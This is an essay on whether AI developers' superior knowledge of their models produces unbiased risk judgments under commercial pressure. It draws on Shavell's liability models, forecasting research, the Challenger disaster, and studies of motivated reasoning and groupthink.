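# Whether AI developers' superior knowledge yields unbiased risk judgments under commercial pressure

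## Why the law cares what AI developers know

Companies that build large AI models know more about them than regulators, courts or the public do. These models can injure people through malfunction or misuse, so somebody has to decide how much testing, safeguarding and delay each one needs. A standard argument in law and economics, the field that judges legal rules by the behaviour they produce, is that the company should make that decision and pay for the harm that follows. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the reasoning in two papers published in 1984.

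A company may know a great deal about its model and still misjudge the danger, especially when it has a product to sell and rivals close behind. This part of the argument deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. How often companies misjudge the danger, and whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate it, affects what liability can achieve and how far anyone should trust developers' safety assessments of their own models.

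### Liability and regulation

Regulation works before harm occurs, or *ex ante*. A legislature or an agency sets requirements, such as tests or official approval, that a company must meet to operate. Under liability, a victim sues after the harm has occurred, and a court may order the injurer to pay damages, normally equal to the harm. Liability prevents accidents only indirectly, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid causing it.

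Courts use two main rules to decide when an injurer must pay for the harm it causes. Under strict liability it pays however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Negligence is the dominant rule (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*), and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives.

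"Care" here means any spending or effort that lowers the chance of harm. For an AI developer, that includes testing, safeguards and delaying a release by a month. "Activity level" means how much of the risky activity takes place. A motorist's care includes driving at a safe speed, while the activity level is the number of miles driven. A developer's activity level includes whether it releases a model, and to how many people. The distinction goes back to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). It matters because a court deciding a negligence case looks at how carefully the defendant acted and rarely asks whether the activity was worth the risk.

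### A model of care

The formal version of the argument is short. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell wrote x for what a party spends on care, p(x) for the probability that it causes harm after spending that much, and h for the size of the harm. More care lowers p, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. Society bears the cost of care and the expected cost of accidents, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

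x + p(x)h.

At the efficient level of care, spending one more dollar on care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. A party that spends less forgoes precautions that would prevent more harm than they cost.

Suppose p(x) = 1/x² and h = 4,000. The unit could be a million dollars.

| Care (x) | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 40 | 50 |
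| 15 | 1 in 225 | 17.8 | 32.8 |
| 20 | 1 in 400 | 10 | 30 |
| 25 | 1 in 625 | 6.4 | 31.4 |
| 40 | 1 in 1,600 | 2.5 | 42.5 |

Total cost is lowest where the derivative, 1 − 8,000/x³, equals zero. That gives x³ = 8,000, so the best level of care is 20 and the total cost is 30. At that level, there is still a 1 in 400 chance of a loss of 4,000, but reducing it further would cost more than it would save.

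Under strict liability, the developer pays for its own care and for any harm, so its expected cost is the same sum that society wants to minimise, and it spends 20 on care without being told to. Under negligence, if the court treats 20 as reasonable care, a developer that spends 20 owes nothing further, but if it spends only 19 it becomes liable and its expected cost rises to just over 30. It therefore spends 20 under this rule too.

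Strict liability and negligence can lead a careful developer to different decisions about whether to release a model. Suppose a release would bring the developer 25 and benefit nobody else. It would cost the developer 20 and cause expected harm of 10, for a full cost of 30, so the model should not be released. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for the harm, so it compares 25 with 30 and holds the model back. Under negligence, a careful developer pays no damages, so it compares 25 with 20 and releases the model. Shavell observed that negligence has the same problem with any conduct that courts find hard to include in a standard of care, such as research and development.

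### Four factors

Regulation would be unnecessary if liability worked this smoothly. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which is preferable: differences in knowledge between the authorities and private parties, the chance that an injurer cannot pay in full, the chance that nobody sues the injurer, and administrative cost.

When parties know more about their own risks than a regulator does, that usually favours liability over regulation. To require the right care, a regulator has to know how dangerous each party is. In Shavell's model, each party knows how dangerous it is, while the regulator knows only how this varies across the whole group. The regulator therefore sets one standard for everyone, and the best it can do is the level that would suit a party posing the average risk.

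If one developer's model could do harm of 500 and another's could do harm of 7,500, a regulator who bases the standard on the average, 4,000, requires care of 20 from both. The right levels are 10 and about 24.7, so the safer company spends too much on care and the more dangerous one too little. The total cost averages 30 per developer under the common standard, against about 26 if each took the care that suited its own model. Strict liability would achieve the lower figure without the court having to know in advance how much harm each model could do. The court would only have to measure any harm that occurred.

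The gap shrinks as parties become more alike, and if both models could do harm of 4,000, the regulator's ignorance would make no difference. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a regulator could in principle write a separate standard for each. But it would still need to find out each company's h, and the company holds most of the evidence.

This reasoning supports strict liability much better than it supports negligence. Shavell's later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), groups negligence with regulation because a court must work out what the right care would have been before it can judge whether a party's care was reasonable, and that takes the same knowledge of risks and precautions that the regulator lacked. This matters for AI because prominent American proposals to make developers answer for harm have relied on negligence. *A Framework for the Private Governance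 of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives California's SB 1047, a bill from the 2023–2024 session, as the leading example.

Private parties do not always know more than regulators about the risks they create. Shavell's example of a risk suited to liability was a man chopping down a tree in his backyard, close to a neighbour's garage. No agency will know as much about that tree as he does. But judging the risk of toxic substances or new drugs may take medical or ecological expertise that an agency can assemble more easily.

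Liability is a weaker incentive to take care when an injurer may be unable to pay for the harm. A company with assets of 500 that causes harm of 4,000 loses only 500, so it takes only as much care as a loss of 500 would justify. In the example, it spends 10 on care instead of 20, which raises the probability of harm from 1 in 400 to 1 in 100 and the total cost to society from 30 to 50. Economists call such an injurer judgment-proof. Even large firms can be judgment-proof if the possible harm is large enough, and Shavell mentioned nuclear accidents and mass exposure to asbestos as examples.

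Escaping lawsuits has the same effect. If only one harm in eight leads to a lawsuit, a developer with ample assets expects to pay an average of 500 per harm of 4,000, so it again spends 10. Injurers may escape suit because victims don't know who hurt them, because the harm surfaces years later, or because it is spread so thinly that no single person finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Courts can compensate by raising damages against the injurers they do hold liable, in this case to eight times the harm, provided the injurer has the money.

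Shavell worked through an example in which possible harms range from $10,000 to $100,000 and the regulator's best single standard is $86.12 of care. Liability did better than regulation when parties had assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of being sued, but regulation did better at $60,000 and 50%. The exact crossing point depends on the numbers Shavell chose, but the example shows that parties' better knowledge of their risks can make liability the better choice even when they often escape suit and cannot pay for the largest harms. Combining liability and regulation often did better than using either alone. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, the best policy combined liability with a lower standard of $70. The standard made the least dangerous parties take at least that much care, and the threat of damages led the rest to take more.

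The last factor, administrative cost, tends to favour liability because courts and lawyers are needed only after harm occurs, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. But each case is expensive, and Shavell cited estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* likewise puts victims' share of tort awards at roughly half, compared with about 85% under the federal scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines.

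### Where AI falls

AI developers, like the owner of the tree in the backyard, know more about the risk they create than regulators do. But AI is more like the hazards that governments regulate in that developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause and may escape suit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that AI harms can be hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is divided among the developer, the companies that build products on its model, and the users. Many of the possible victims have no dealings with the developer. The damage from the worst outcomes that people worry about would exceed any company's assets. If liability deserves the leading role in controlling AI risk, it is mostly because developers know more about that risk.

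*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes tort law, under which victims sue for injuries, as the current American default for governing the development of frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The paper argues against keeping it as the primary tool. Its main objection concerns liability for harm that customers do with a model. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company over a call, and the paper treats AI as a similar all-purpose technology, with so many possible misuses that almost any of them might count as foreseeable. This is a dispute about what belongs in h, and it would remain even if developers judged every risk perfectly.

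According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know what data they trained their models on, what safety problems came up during development, and how the models did on internal tests, and much of this never becomes public. Companies have some good reasons to withhold it, including security and trade secrets. Outsiders cannot easily check by building a comparable model, since training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading companies also use more capable systems in-house than any they sell.

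Developers gain other information once a model is in use, from usage logs that show what people ask it to do and incident records that show what went wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists usage data and incident reports, alongside test results, among the evidence that risk estimates should draw on, and treats how to combine them as an unsolved problem. Outsiders may have no evidence about models that a company uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report those models' capabilities, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who oversees them.

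Economists call all of this private information, meaning facts that one side has and the other lacks. It affects regulation as well as liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that regulators find it hard not to defer to the firms they regulate when those firms hold most of the technical knowledge.

### The hidden premise

The likelihood of harm, p, and its severity, h, must be estimated from the facts, and a developer decides how much care to take based on its own estimates. The result that strict liability leads it to spend 20 therefore depends on the developer having the relevant facts and interpreting them correctly. Shavell stated the second condition explicitly, supposing that parties have "perfect knowledge of the risks they create", and relaxed it later in the same paper by letting the regulator know something about the risk that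 the parties do not.

The premise that someone who knows more about a risk also judges it well is a fairly harmless simplification for a man chopping down a tree. He can see which way the trunk leans, and he gains little by fooling himself about it. An AI developer has to estimate the chance of events that may never have happened before, using tests that measure danger imperfectly, and a high estimate could delay a product it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Its private information may be excellent, but its risk judgment may not be as good, and the case for letting developers choose their level of care depends on whether it is.

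## The difference between holding facts and judging risk

Four steps connect what a developer knows to how safe its model turns out to be. The developer holds evidence, forms a belief about the risk, makes a statement about it and decides what to do, and any of these steps can go wrong. A developer that never tests whether its model could help someone make a weapon lacks evidence about that risk. Another may run the test, wrongly blame the test for worrying results and underestimate the risk. A third may believe the risk is high but publish a more reassuring account. A fourth may judge the risk correctly and report it honestly but release the model anyway, because it could never pay for the worst harm and so stands to lose less than the full damage.

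Private information gives a company an advantage in knowing the facts, but not in judging the risk. Further testing helps a company that lacks evidence, but it may do little for one that misinterprets the results it already has.

### Information, bias and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a game. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability that both tosses come up heads. Someone who knows nothing about the tosses should always answer 25%. Someone who learns the result of the first toss should answer 0% after tails and 50% after heads. A forecaster has information when their answers vary with the outcome in this way.

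Bias is error that leans in one direction. For example, when estimating the chance that a fair coin lands heads twice in a row, a forecaster who sees the first toss but wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will answer 0% or 60%, which averages 30% instead of 25%. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will answer 0% or 50%, which is right on average but useless.

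A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and average over many rounds, so lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Answers | Average answer | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Knows the first toss | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
| Knows the first toss, biased | 0% or 60% | 30% | 0.13 |
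| Misled by an unrelated toss | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.25 |

The biased forecaster does almost as well as the unbiased one with the same information, and much better than the one who knows nothing.

Information and bias can also change separately. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared language models rewarded for forecasting under different scoring rules. One rule reduced bias the most, while a different rule most improved the information in the forecasts.

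### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so that about one in ten events given a 10% chance occur. Resolution, which medical statisticians call discrimination, is the ability to tell risky cases from safe ones. Some medical formulas have good resolution without being well calibrated.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two formulas, NICE Framingham and QRISK2, for predicting whether a person will develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. In a study of 2 million British patients, Framingham scored 0.776 and QRISK2 scored 0.771 on a standard measure of resolution, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Framingham's resolution was slightly better, but its probabilities were too high. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, they would treat 206 of every 1,000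 men aged 35 to 74 using Framingham and 110 using QRISK2.

An AI developer could rank ten models in exactly the right order of danger and still put each risk at a tenth of its true value. The ranking would help it choose which model to test first, but not how much to spend on safeguards or whether to release a model at all, because those decisions depend on the size of the risk. Staff who know a system well can often say which of two failures is more likely, and outsiders can easily mistake that skill for calibration, which is how closely estimated probabilities match actual frequencies. Researchers neglect calibration too. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that medical studies of machine-learning predictions omit it more often than any other measure of performance.

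### Ignorance and optimism

Parties can also misjudge a risk because they lack some of the facts. In an extension of the basic model, Shavell split the harm into two parts, h = h₁ + h₂. Each party knows h₁, which depends on its own circumstances. Only the regulator knows h₂, which is the same for everyone and might be the toxicity of a chemical that many firms use. The parties know only the correct probability of each possible value of h₂, and they act on those probabilities.

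In Shavell's numerical example, the harm h₂ is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000, so the parties estimate it at $10,000. Overestimates and underestimates cancel over many hazards, but not for any one hazard. If h₂ is $20,000, every party underestimates it by $10,000.

A regulator can make up for this. In the earlier case, where parties had assets of $80,000 and faced a 90% chance of suit, the best standard to combine with liability stayed at $70 if h₂ was $10,000 but rose to $81 if it was $20,000. If h₂ was zero, the parties were already taking more than enough care and needed no standard. Liability alone still did better than regulation alone in this example, so there was reason to rely on the parties' knowledge even when they were moderately ignorant.

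Optimism is a different problem from ignorance and needs a different remedy. A party that always assumed h₂ was zero would underestimate the harm by $10,000 on average, however many hazards it faced. Shavell had to assume that the regulator did not simply tell the parties what h₂ was, perhaps because the information was too technical to convey. Telling them would end their ignorance, but an optimistic party might discount what it was told.

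Asking more people does not remove a bias they share. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging of forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. A developer that averages the risk estimates of twenty employees will get a steadier estimate, but it will still be biased if they all lean the same way.

### When a biased expert is the better judge

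A biased judge may still be the best one available. Mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance, which measures how widely a judge's estimates scatter around their own average. A well-informed judge with some bias but little variance can therefore have a smaller error than an unbiased judge with more variance.

Small probabilities are easiest to compare in powers of ten, where an error of 1 means an estimate ten times too high or too low. Suppose a developer's estimates are too low by 0.5 on average (a factor of about 3.2), with a spread of 0.3 (a factor of 2). A regulator has no bias but knows less, so its estimates have a spread of 0.8 (a factor of 6.3). These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

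- Developer: 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34
- Regulator: 0² + 0.8² = 0.64

If the true probability of harm is 1 in 1,000 and the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the developer's estimates fall between 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 6,300, while two-thirds of the regulator's fall between 1 in 160 and 1 in 6,300. The developer is too optimistic about 95% of the time but is usually closer to the truth. It remains more accurate until its bias reaches about 0.74 (the square root of 0.64 − 0.09), or a factor of 5.5.

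Some evidence supports giving noise this much weight. Satopää and colleagues studied forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which training, teamwork and the tracking of talented forecasters all improved accuracy. Each worked mainly by reducing noise, even the training, which was designed to reduce bias. But those forecasters had little reason to prefer one answer to another, unlike a company with a product to sell.

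The comparison also favors the developer in two ways. First, squared error penalizes an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low equally, although underestimating a disaster may do far more harm than overestimating it. Second, a regulator can reduce noise by commissioning more assessments. Averaging two independent estimates would lower the regulator's score from 0.64 to 0.32, slightly better than the developer's single estimate, whereas the developer's score would never fall below 0.25 however many of its own estimates it averaged. Averaging would help the regulator much less if its assessors' mistakes were not independent, for instance because they all lacked the same facts.

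If outsiders knew the developer's bias, they could correct for it by multiplying its estimates by 3.2. The remaining error would be only 0.09, far smaller than the regulator could achieve alone. Correction should be easy in some fields, such as forecasting company earnings, where anyone can check forecasts against published results. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018), a study of earnings analysts, notes that systematic bias is simple to observe and correct, but still found it widespread among the analysts.

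AI developers' forecasts of disaster are hard to check. Satopää and colleagues consider it difficult, and arguably impossible, to separate bias from noise in forecasts of a single event. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggestion that a precise calibration curve needs at least 200 cases in which the event happened and 200 in which it did not. If one model release in 1,000 led to a disaster, observing 200 disasters would take about 200,000 releases. Minor harms are common enough to count, but a company that predicts them well may still misjudge catastrophes. Its bias may also change as its finances or rivals change, and if it expects outsiders to scale up its figures to correct for bias, it can adjust what it reports.

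### The *Challenger* estimates

A large enough bias can show up in a few cases. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a booster rocket joint. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers.

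The managers' estimate implied about a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing a shuttle in the first 25 flights, while the engineers' estimate implied a chance of more than 1 in 5. One accident was enough to discredit the managers' estimate, though it could not show that the engineers' was correct.

Some of the disagreement arose because people had different facts. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who approved the launch did not know about the recent O-ring problems or that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, opposed launching in the cold. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. Warnings lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. The Commission reported that in February 1985, an 18-page analysis that noted the effect of low temperature became a one-page chart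 for senior officials, with the risk described as acceptable and no mention of temperature.

Managers and engineers at Thiokol had the same charts the night before the Challenger launch, so missing facts do not explain why the company changed its advice. Thiokol first recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. After NASA officials objected, four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation over the strong objections of two engineers. Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, had presented the original advice but changed his position after a colleague asked him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

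Lund's failure may have been in the decision, with his estimate of the risk unchanged. He testified that the company normally had to show it was ready to fly, but that evening its managers ended up trying to prove the booster would fail, and they could not. Someone who thinks a launch is dangerous will give different advice depending on whether they have to prove it is safe or prove it is unsafe.

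In another case, people clearly drew different conclusions from the same measurement. On an earlier cold flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all. He saw the damage as a sign that something was wrong, and thought it gave no assurance that the next erosion would not be deeper.

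The managers also had temperature data that they did not use properly. They looked only at flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred at anything from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. Including the undamaged flights would have shown that O-rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

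The estimates for the shuttle's main engines support the same conclusion. Feynman (1987) later described a briefing at which he asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all put it at about 1 in 200. The manager, who had trained as an engineer, first declined to give a number and then said 1 in 100,000. Feynman told him that managers and engineers differed in their "information and knowledge". The engineers may well have known the hardware better, but it is hard to think of a missing fact that would justify an estimate 500 times lower.

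Closeness to the hardware did not guarantee a realistic estimate either. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put the risk at 1 in 10,000, while those at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300 and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Rocketdyne presumably knew its engines best, yet only NASA management gave a lower estimate.

Hindsight makes it possible to roughly separate ignorance from poor judgment. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the early risks. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, reports the result as 1 in 10 for the 16 flights up to and including *Challenger*. Even the engineers had been about ten times too optimistic.

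But some of that risk was hidden from everyone. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) estimated that the true risk before *Challenger*'s last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have found, so such an analysis would have given roughly 1 in 50. The engineers' figure was half that, and the managers' was 2,000 times lower. This compares reconstructed estimates with round numbers, but the managers' figure was so low that even large errors would not change the conclusion. The managers lacked some facts, but most of the gap must have come from how they interpreted the facts they had, or from what they chose to say.

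Feynman could not tell whether NASA's managers quoted a tiny risk of shuttle failure to reassure the government and protect their funding, or sincerely believed it. But he found that NASA did better with the shuttle's flight software, where engineers and managers communicated well and did not relax their standards. A separate group tested the programs as a customer would, and any error it found counted as very serious.

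## How incentives and optimism distort sincere judgment

NASA's managers may well have believed their estimate of 1 in 100,000. People can underestimate a risk without lying, and psychologists and economists have studied for decades how people sincerely come to believe what suits them. This matters for liability because a company that sincerely underestimates a risk will spend too little on precautions, even if it expects to pay for every harm.

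### Believing what suits you

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked college students how their chances of experiencing various events compared with their classmates'. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad events less likely. Psychologists call this unrealistic optimism, though some of it may be a statistical illusion. If one student in twenty will develop a disease and the other nineteen have some reason to think they are safe, most of the class can truthfully report a below-average risk. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) notes a similar dispute over later studies in which people seemed to discount bad news about their own futures, where critics replied that unbiased reasoners could produce the same pattern.

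Motivated reasoning can make people too optimistic. Ziva Kunda, another psychologist, argued in a 1990 review that people who want to reach a conclusion look for reasons that would satisfy a neutral observer, and that their wishes influence which memories and rules of inference they use. Because they need a defensible argument, they have the most room for bias when the evidence is ambiguous. The claim that a partly eroded O-ring had a safety factor of three fits Kunda's account, since it used a real measurement and sounded like engineering.

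People also lean towards their own side when they judge what is fair or likely, which economists call self-serving bias. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) lists several mock-trial experiments. In one, with 160 participants, people arguing for the plaintiff predicted an award from the judge $14,527 higher than people arguing for the defendant did. In another, with 94 participants, the researchers varied whether people learned their side before or after reading the case file. Opponents who learned it beforehand disagreed far more about the likely award. The difference was about 0.9 standard deviations, though a later replication put it at about 0.4.

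The timing suggests that much of the bias enters while people are reading the evidence. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) likewise traces the bias to selective evaluation of information. Babcock and Loewenstein found that the bias makes negotiations break down, that bargainers can be taught to resist it to some extent, and that it also affects real pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Staff who test an AI model for its developer are like the litigants who knew their side first, because they know which result their employer wants before they see any data.

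Arguing a case can also persuade the person who argues it. Schwardmann and colleagues studied 473 debaters at four international tournaments, where organisers randomly assigned them to argue for or against each motion. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before speaking, they estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, and accurate answers improved their chance of a cash prize. Each side's answers leaned towards the facts that helped its case, and the two sides differed by about 7 percentage points. Debaters were also about 6 points more confident that their side of the motion would win in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference.

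Both gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation and stayed roughly that large after participants had heard the other side for an hour. The gap in factual beliefs lasted into the next day. A third measure, donations to charities linked to the motion, showed no clear effect before the debate. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies, so laboratory figures probably overstate the effect outside the laboratory.

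Self-persuasion may persist because it helps people persuade others. Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which people became more confident of their own test performance when they could earn money by persuading others, and this confidence made them more persuasive. A developer has to reassure customers, investors and officials, and employees who believe in the product will probably do that better.

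### Judging on behalf of a client

The experiments closest to a developer's position concern conflicts of interest. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked whether people who have represented one side can set that role aside when accuracy is in their interest.

The first experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five difficult accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were advising an outside investor. The company's auditors approved 29% of its accounting choices, compared with 21% for the investor's advisers. The difference was modest, about 0.4 standard deviations, but it was produced by a single sentence saying who the client was. The auditors also had reason to be careful, since they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen,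 which collapsed after a criminal conviction.

In the second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, playing the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. All four read the same information. After the agents advised their clients, the experimenters asked each agent for a private, impartial valuation and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's figure. The panel's figure was $14 million. Sellers' agents averaged $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million, a gap of more than one standard deviation.

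Some agents earned a flat fee, some took a share of their client's gains and some hoped for repeat business. The type of pay made no significant difference to the bias in their private valuations, and agents on a flat fee also favoured their clients. But with only 56 agents spread over six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. In a third experiment, with another 112 people and only flat fees, the private valuations were $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Getting to know the client made no significant difference either.

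The agents knew their roles had influenced them but underestimated how much. In the third experiment, sellers' agents thought their estimates were about $1.1 million too high and buyers' agents thought theirs were about $0.6 million too low, but both groups were roughly $2.5 million from the experts' figure. More than half bet they were within $1.5 million of it, but only a quarter were. They may have privately known better and wanted to stay consistent with their public advice. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that working professionals would feel the same pressure more strongly.

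### Whether paying for accuracy helps

Liability partly rewards accuracy, because a developer that misjudges a risk will either waste money on care or pay damages it could have avoided. Small payments for accuracy did not remove the bias in the experiments above. At two tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50. The gap in factual beliefs did not shrink. The gap in confidence fell from about 9 points to 5, but that change could have been due to chance.

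Other research is mixed. Engelmann and colleagues cite a study in which payments of up to $50 failed to correct football fans' excessive hopes for their team, and another in which payment did not reduce people's optimism about bad events in their own lives. But they also cite evidence that payment reduces self-serving errors of memory, and that people are less optimistic about real events than about hypothetical ones.

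Their own experiments help explain the disagreement. In the first four, 1,114 people said which of two patterns had appeared on a screen. One pattern could bring a mild electric shock or a loss of money. Participants' answers couldn't change that, so their best strategy was to be accurate. They correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns but only 69.8% of the threatening ones. A fifth experiment, with 600 people, found this wishful thinking when participants could lose money but not when they could gain it, which may be why earlier studies using gains had found so little.

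Engelmann and colleagues modelled the size of the bias as

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ).

Here Z is how bad the shock or loss would be, q is its probability after a threatening pattern, and σ is how much the person suffers from dreading it. M is the reward for accuracy. The last term, λ, is the mental effort of fooling oneself, which rises as the evidence gets clearer. The formula implies that clearer evidence and larger rewards should both reduce wishful thinking.

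Clearer evidence reduced wishful thinking in all four experiments. Larger bonuses did not in the first three, even when they were up to 200 times as large. People took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder, but the patterns were ambiguous and looking at them for longer did not make them clearer. In the fourth experiment, people had unlimited time to judge which colour of dot was more common. A larger bonus reduced wishful thinking among those who sometimes counted the dots, but not among those who never did. People chose for themselves whether to count, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result makes sense because counting gave people better evidence.

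If the same holds for AI developers, liability will improve their risk judgments mainly by giving them a reason to pay for more informative tests. It will help less where no affordable test can settle the question, as is often the case for disasters that have never happened. Unlike a bonus, damages are also themselves something to dread. Doubling them would raise both M and Z but leave λ unchanged, so the formula implies more wishful thinking. This is an extrapolation, and in the experiments a larger loss had no clear effect on the bias. Developers can also reduce their dread by taking more care, which the participants could not do.

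### How denial spreads

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, shows how colleagues in an organisation can reinforce each other's errors instead of correcting them, even when they have no desire to conform and learn nothing from watching each other.

In the model, members of a group decide whether to keep working on a joint project. Each member's payoff depends on both their own work and everyone else's. They all see the same warning that the project has gone bad, and each can face it or put it out of mind. Denial makes waiting for the outcome more pleasant, but it also leads people to keep working when they should stop.

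Suppose each member eventually gains 10 if everyone works on a good project and loses 10 if everyone works on a bad one. Before the warning, the project had a 90% chance of being good. A quarter of the result depends on a member's own work and three-quarters on the others', and working costs 1. While waiting for the result, a member gets 0.3 units of pleasure from each unit of expected gain and 0.3 units of dread from each unit of expected loss.

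| After the warning | If the others face it | If the others deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff expected by a member who faces it | 0 | −7.5 |
| Payoff expected by a member who denies it | 10 | 8 |
| Comfort gained by denial (0.3 × the difference) | 3 | 4.65 |
| Cost of denial (1 for work, 2.5 for the damage it does) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Better choice | Face it | Deny it |

If the others accept the warning, they stop working and nobody is hurt, so the truth is bearable. If they deny it, they carry on, and a member who accepts it expects a loss of 7.5 that they cannot prevent. Denial then offers more relief with the same downside. (Its expected payoff in this column is 8 because habitual deniers know that their good impressions prove little, so they fall back on the original 90%.) The same people can therefore all accept the same warning or all deny it, depending on what they expect of each other,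 which Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion".

Denial spreads this way only if it harms the other members. When a colleague's optimism helps everyone, as it may in a small company that needs hard work to survive, it makes bad news easier for the others to accept. Bénabou suggests that can-do optimism may therefore serve a young company well and become dangerous once the stakes grow. Enterprises are most at risk when they have new and complex technology, a small chance of disaster, and members who cannot easily leave. Beliefs also tend to spread from managers to workers, because workers can lose their jobs when a manager makes mistakes, whereas workers' mistakes affect the manager less.

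The firm-level evidence for this consists mostly of case studies. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares, and most never sold although they could have. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its stock until the end. Bénabou also cites a study of the American housing bubble, which found that managers who worked on mortgage securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts of other industries. People who knew the product best were risking their own money on it, which is hard to explain if they were only deceiving others.

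In *Organized illusions*, law professor Donald Langevoort (1997) offered a less formal explanation for sincere corporate optimism. He questioned the assumption in legal scholarship that companies behave rationally, and argued that managers may mislead investors because they have first misled themselves. Executives depend on reports from subordinates, who have reasons to soften bad news. Managers committed to a plan tend to read ambiguous signs as confirming it. Optimism also keeps staff motivated, so a company can benefit from it for years before it causes harm.

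In Langevoort's account, risk estimates can become badly distorted even if no one deceives themselves very much. If four layers of management each reduced a risk estimate by 20%, the figure reaching the top would be about 41% of the original. Letting engineers report directly to the board would avoid this filtering, but it would do little if the board did not want to know about the risks.

### A developer before a launch

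Suppose an AI developer has announced a launch date and its staff hold shares in the company. Each person's wealth then depends on colleagues' decisions, as in Bénabou's model. Staff who have spent months telling customers that the AI model is safe have been arguing for one side, like the debaters. Because of the launch date, everyone knows which test results would be welcome, and there is less time for further tests, the developer's equivalent of counting the dots.

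None of these studies observed people who build AI models. Bénabou's model implies that owning shares should encourage denial by tying employees' fortunes together. Moore and colleagues found that being on one side was enough to bias judgment, and that the form of payment made no detectable difference. If they are right, an employee without shares may be nearly as biased as one with them, and a company could not restore neutral judgment just by changing how it pays its safety staff. AI researchers who can easily find work elsewhere are also less dependent on their company's fate than the employees in Bénabou's model, although Enron's employees could have sold their shares and didn't.

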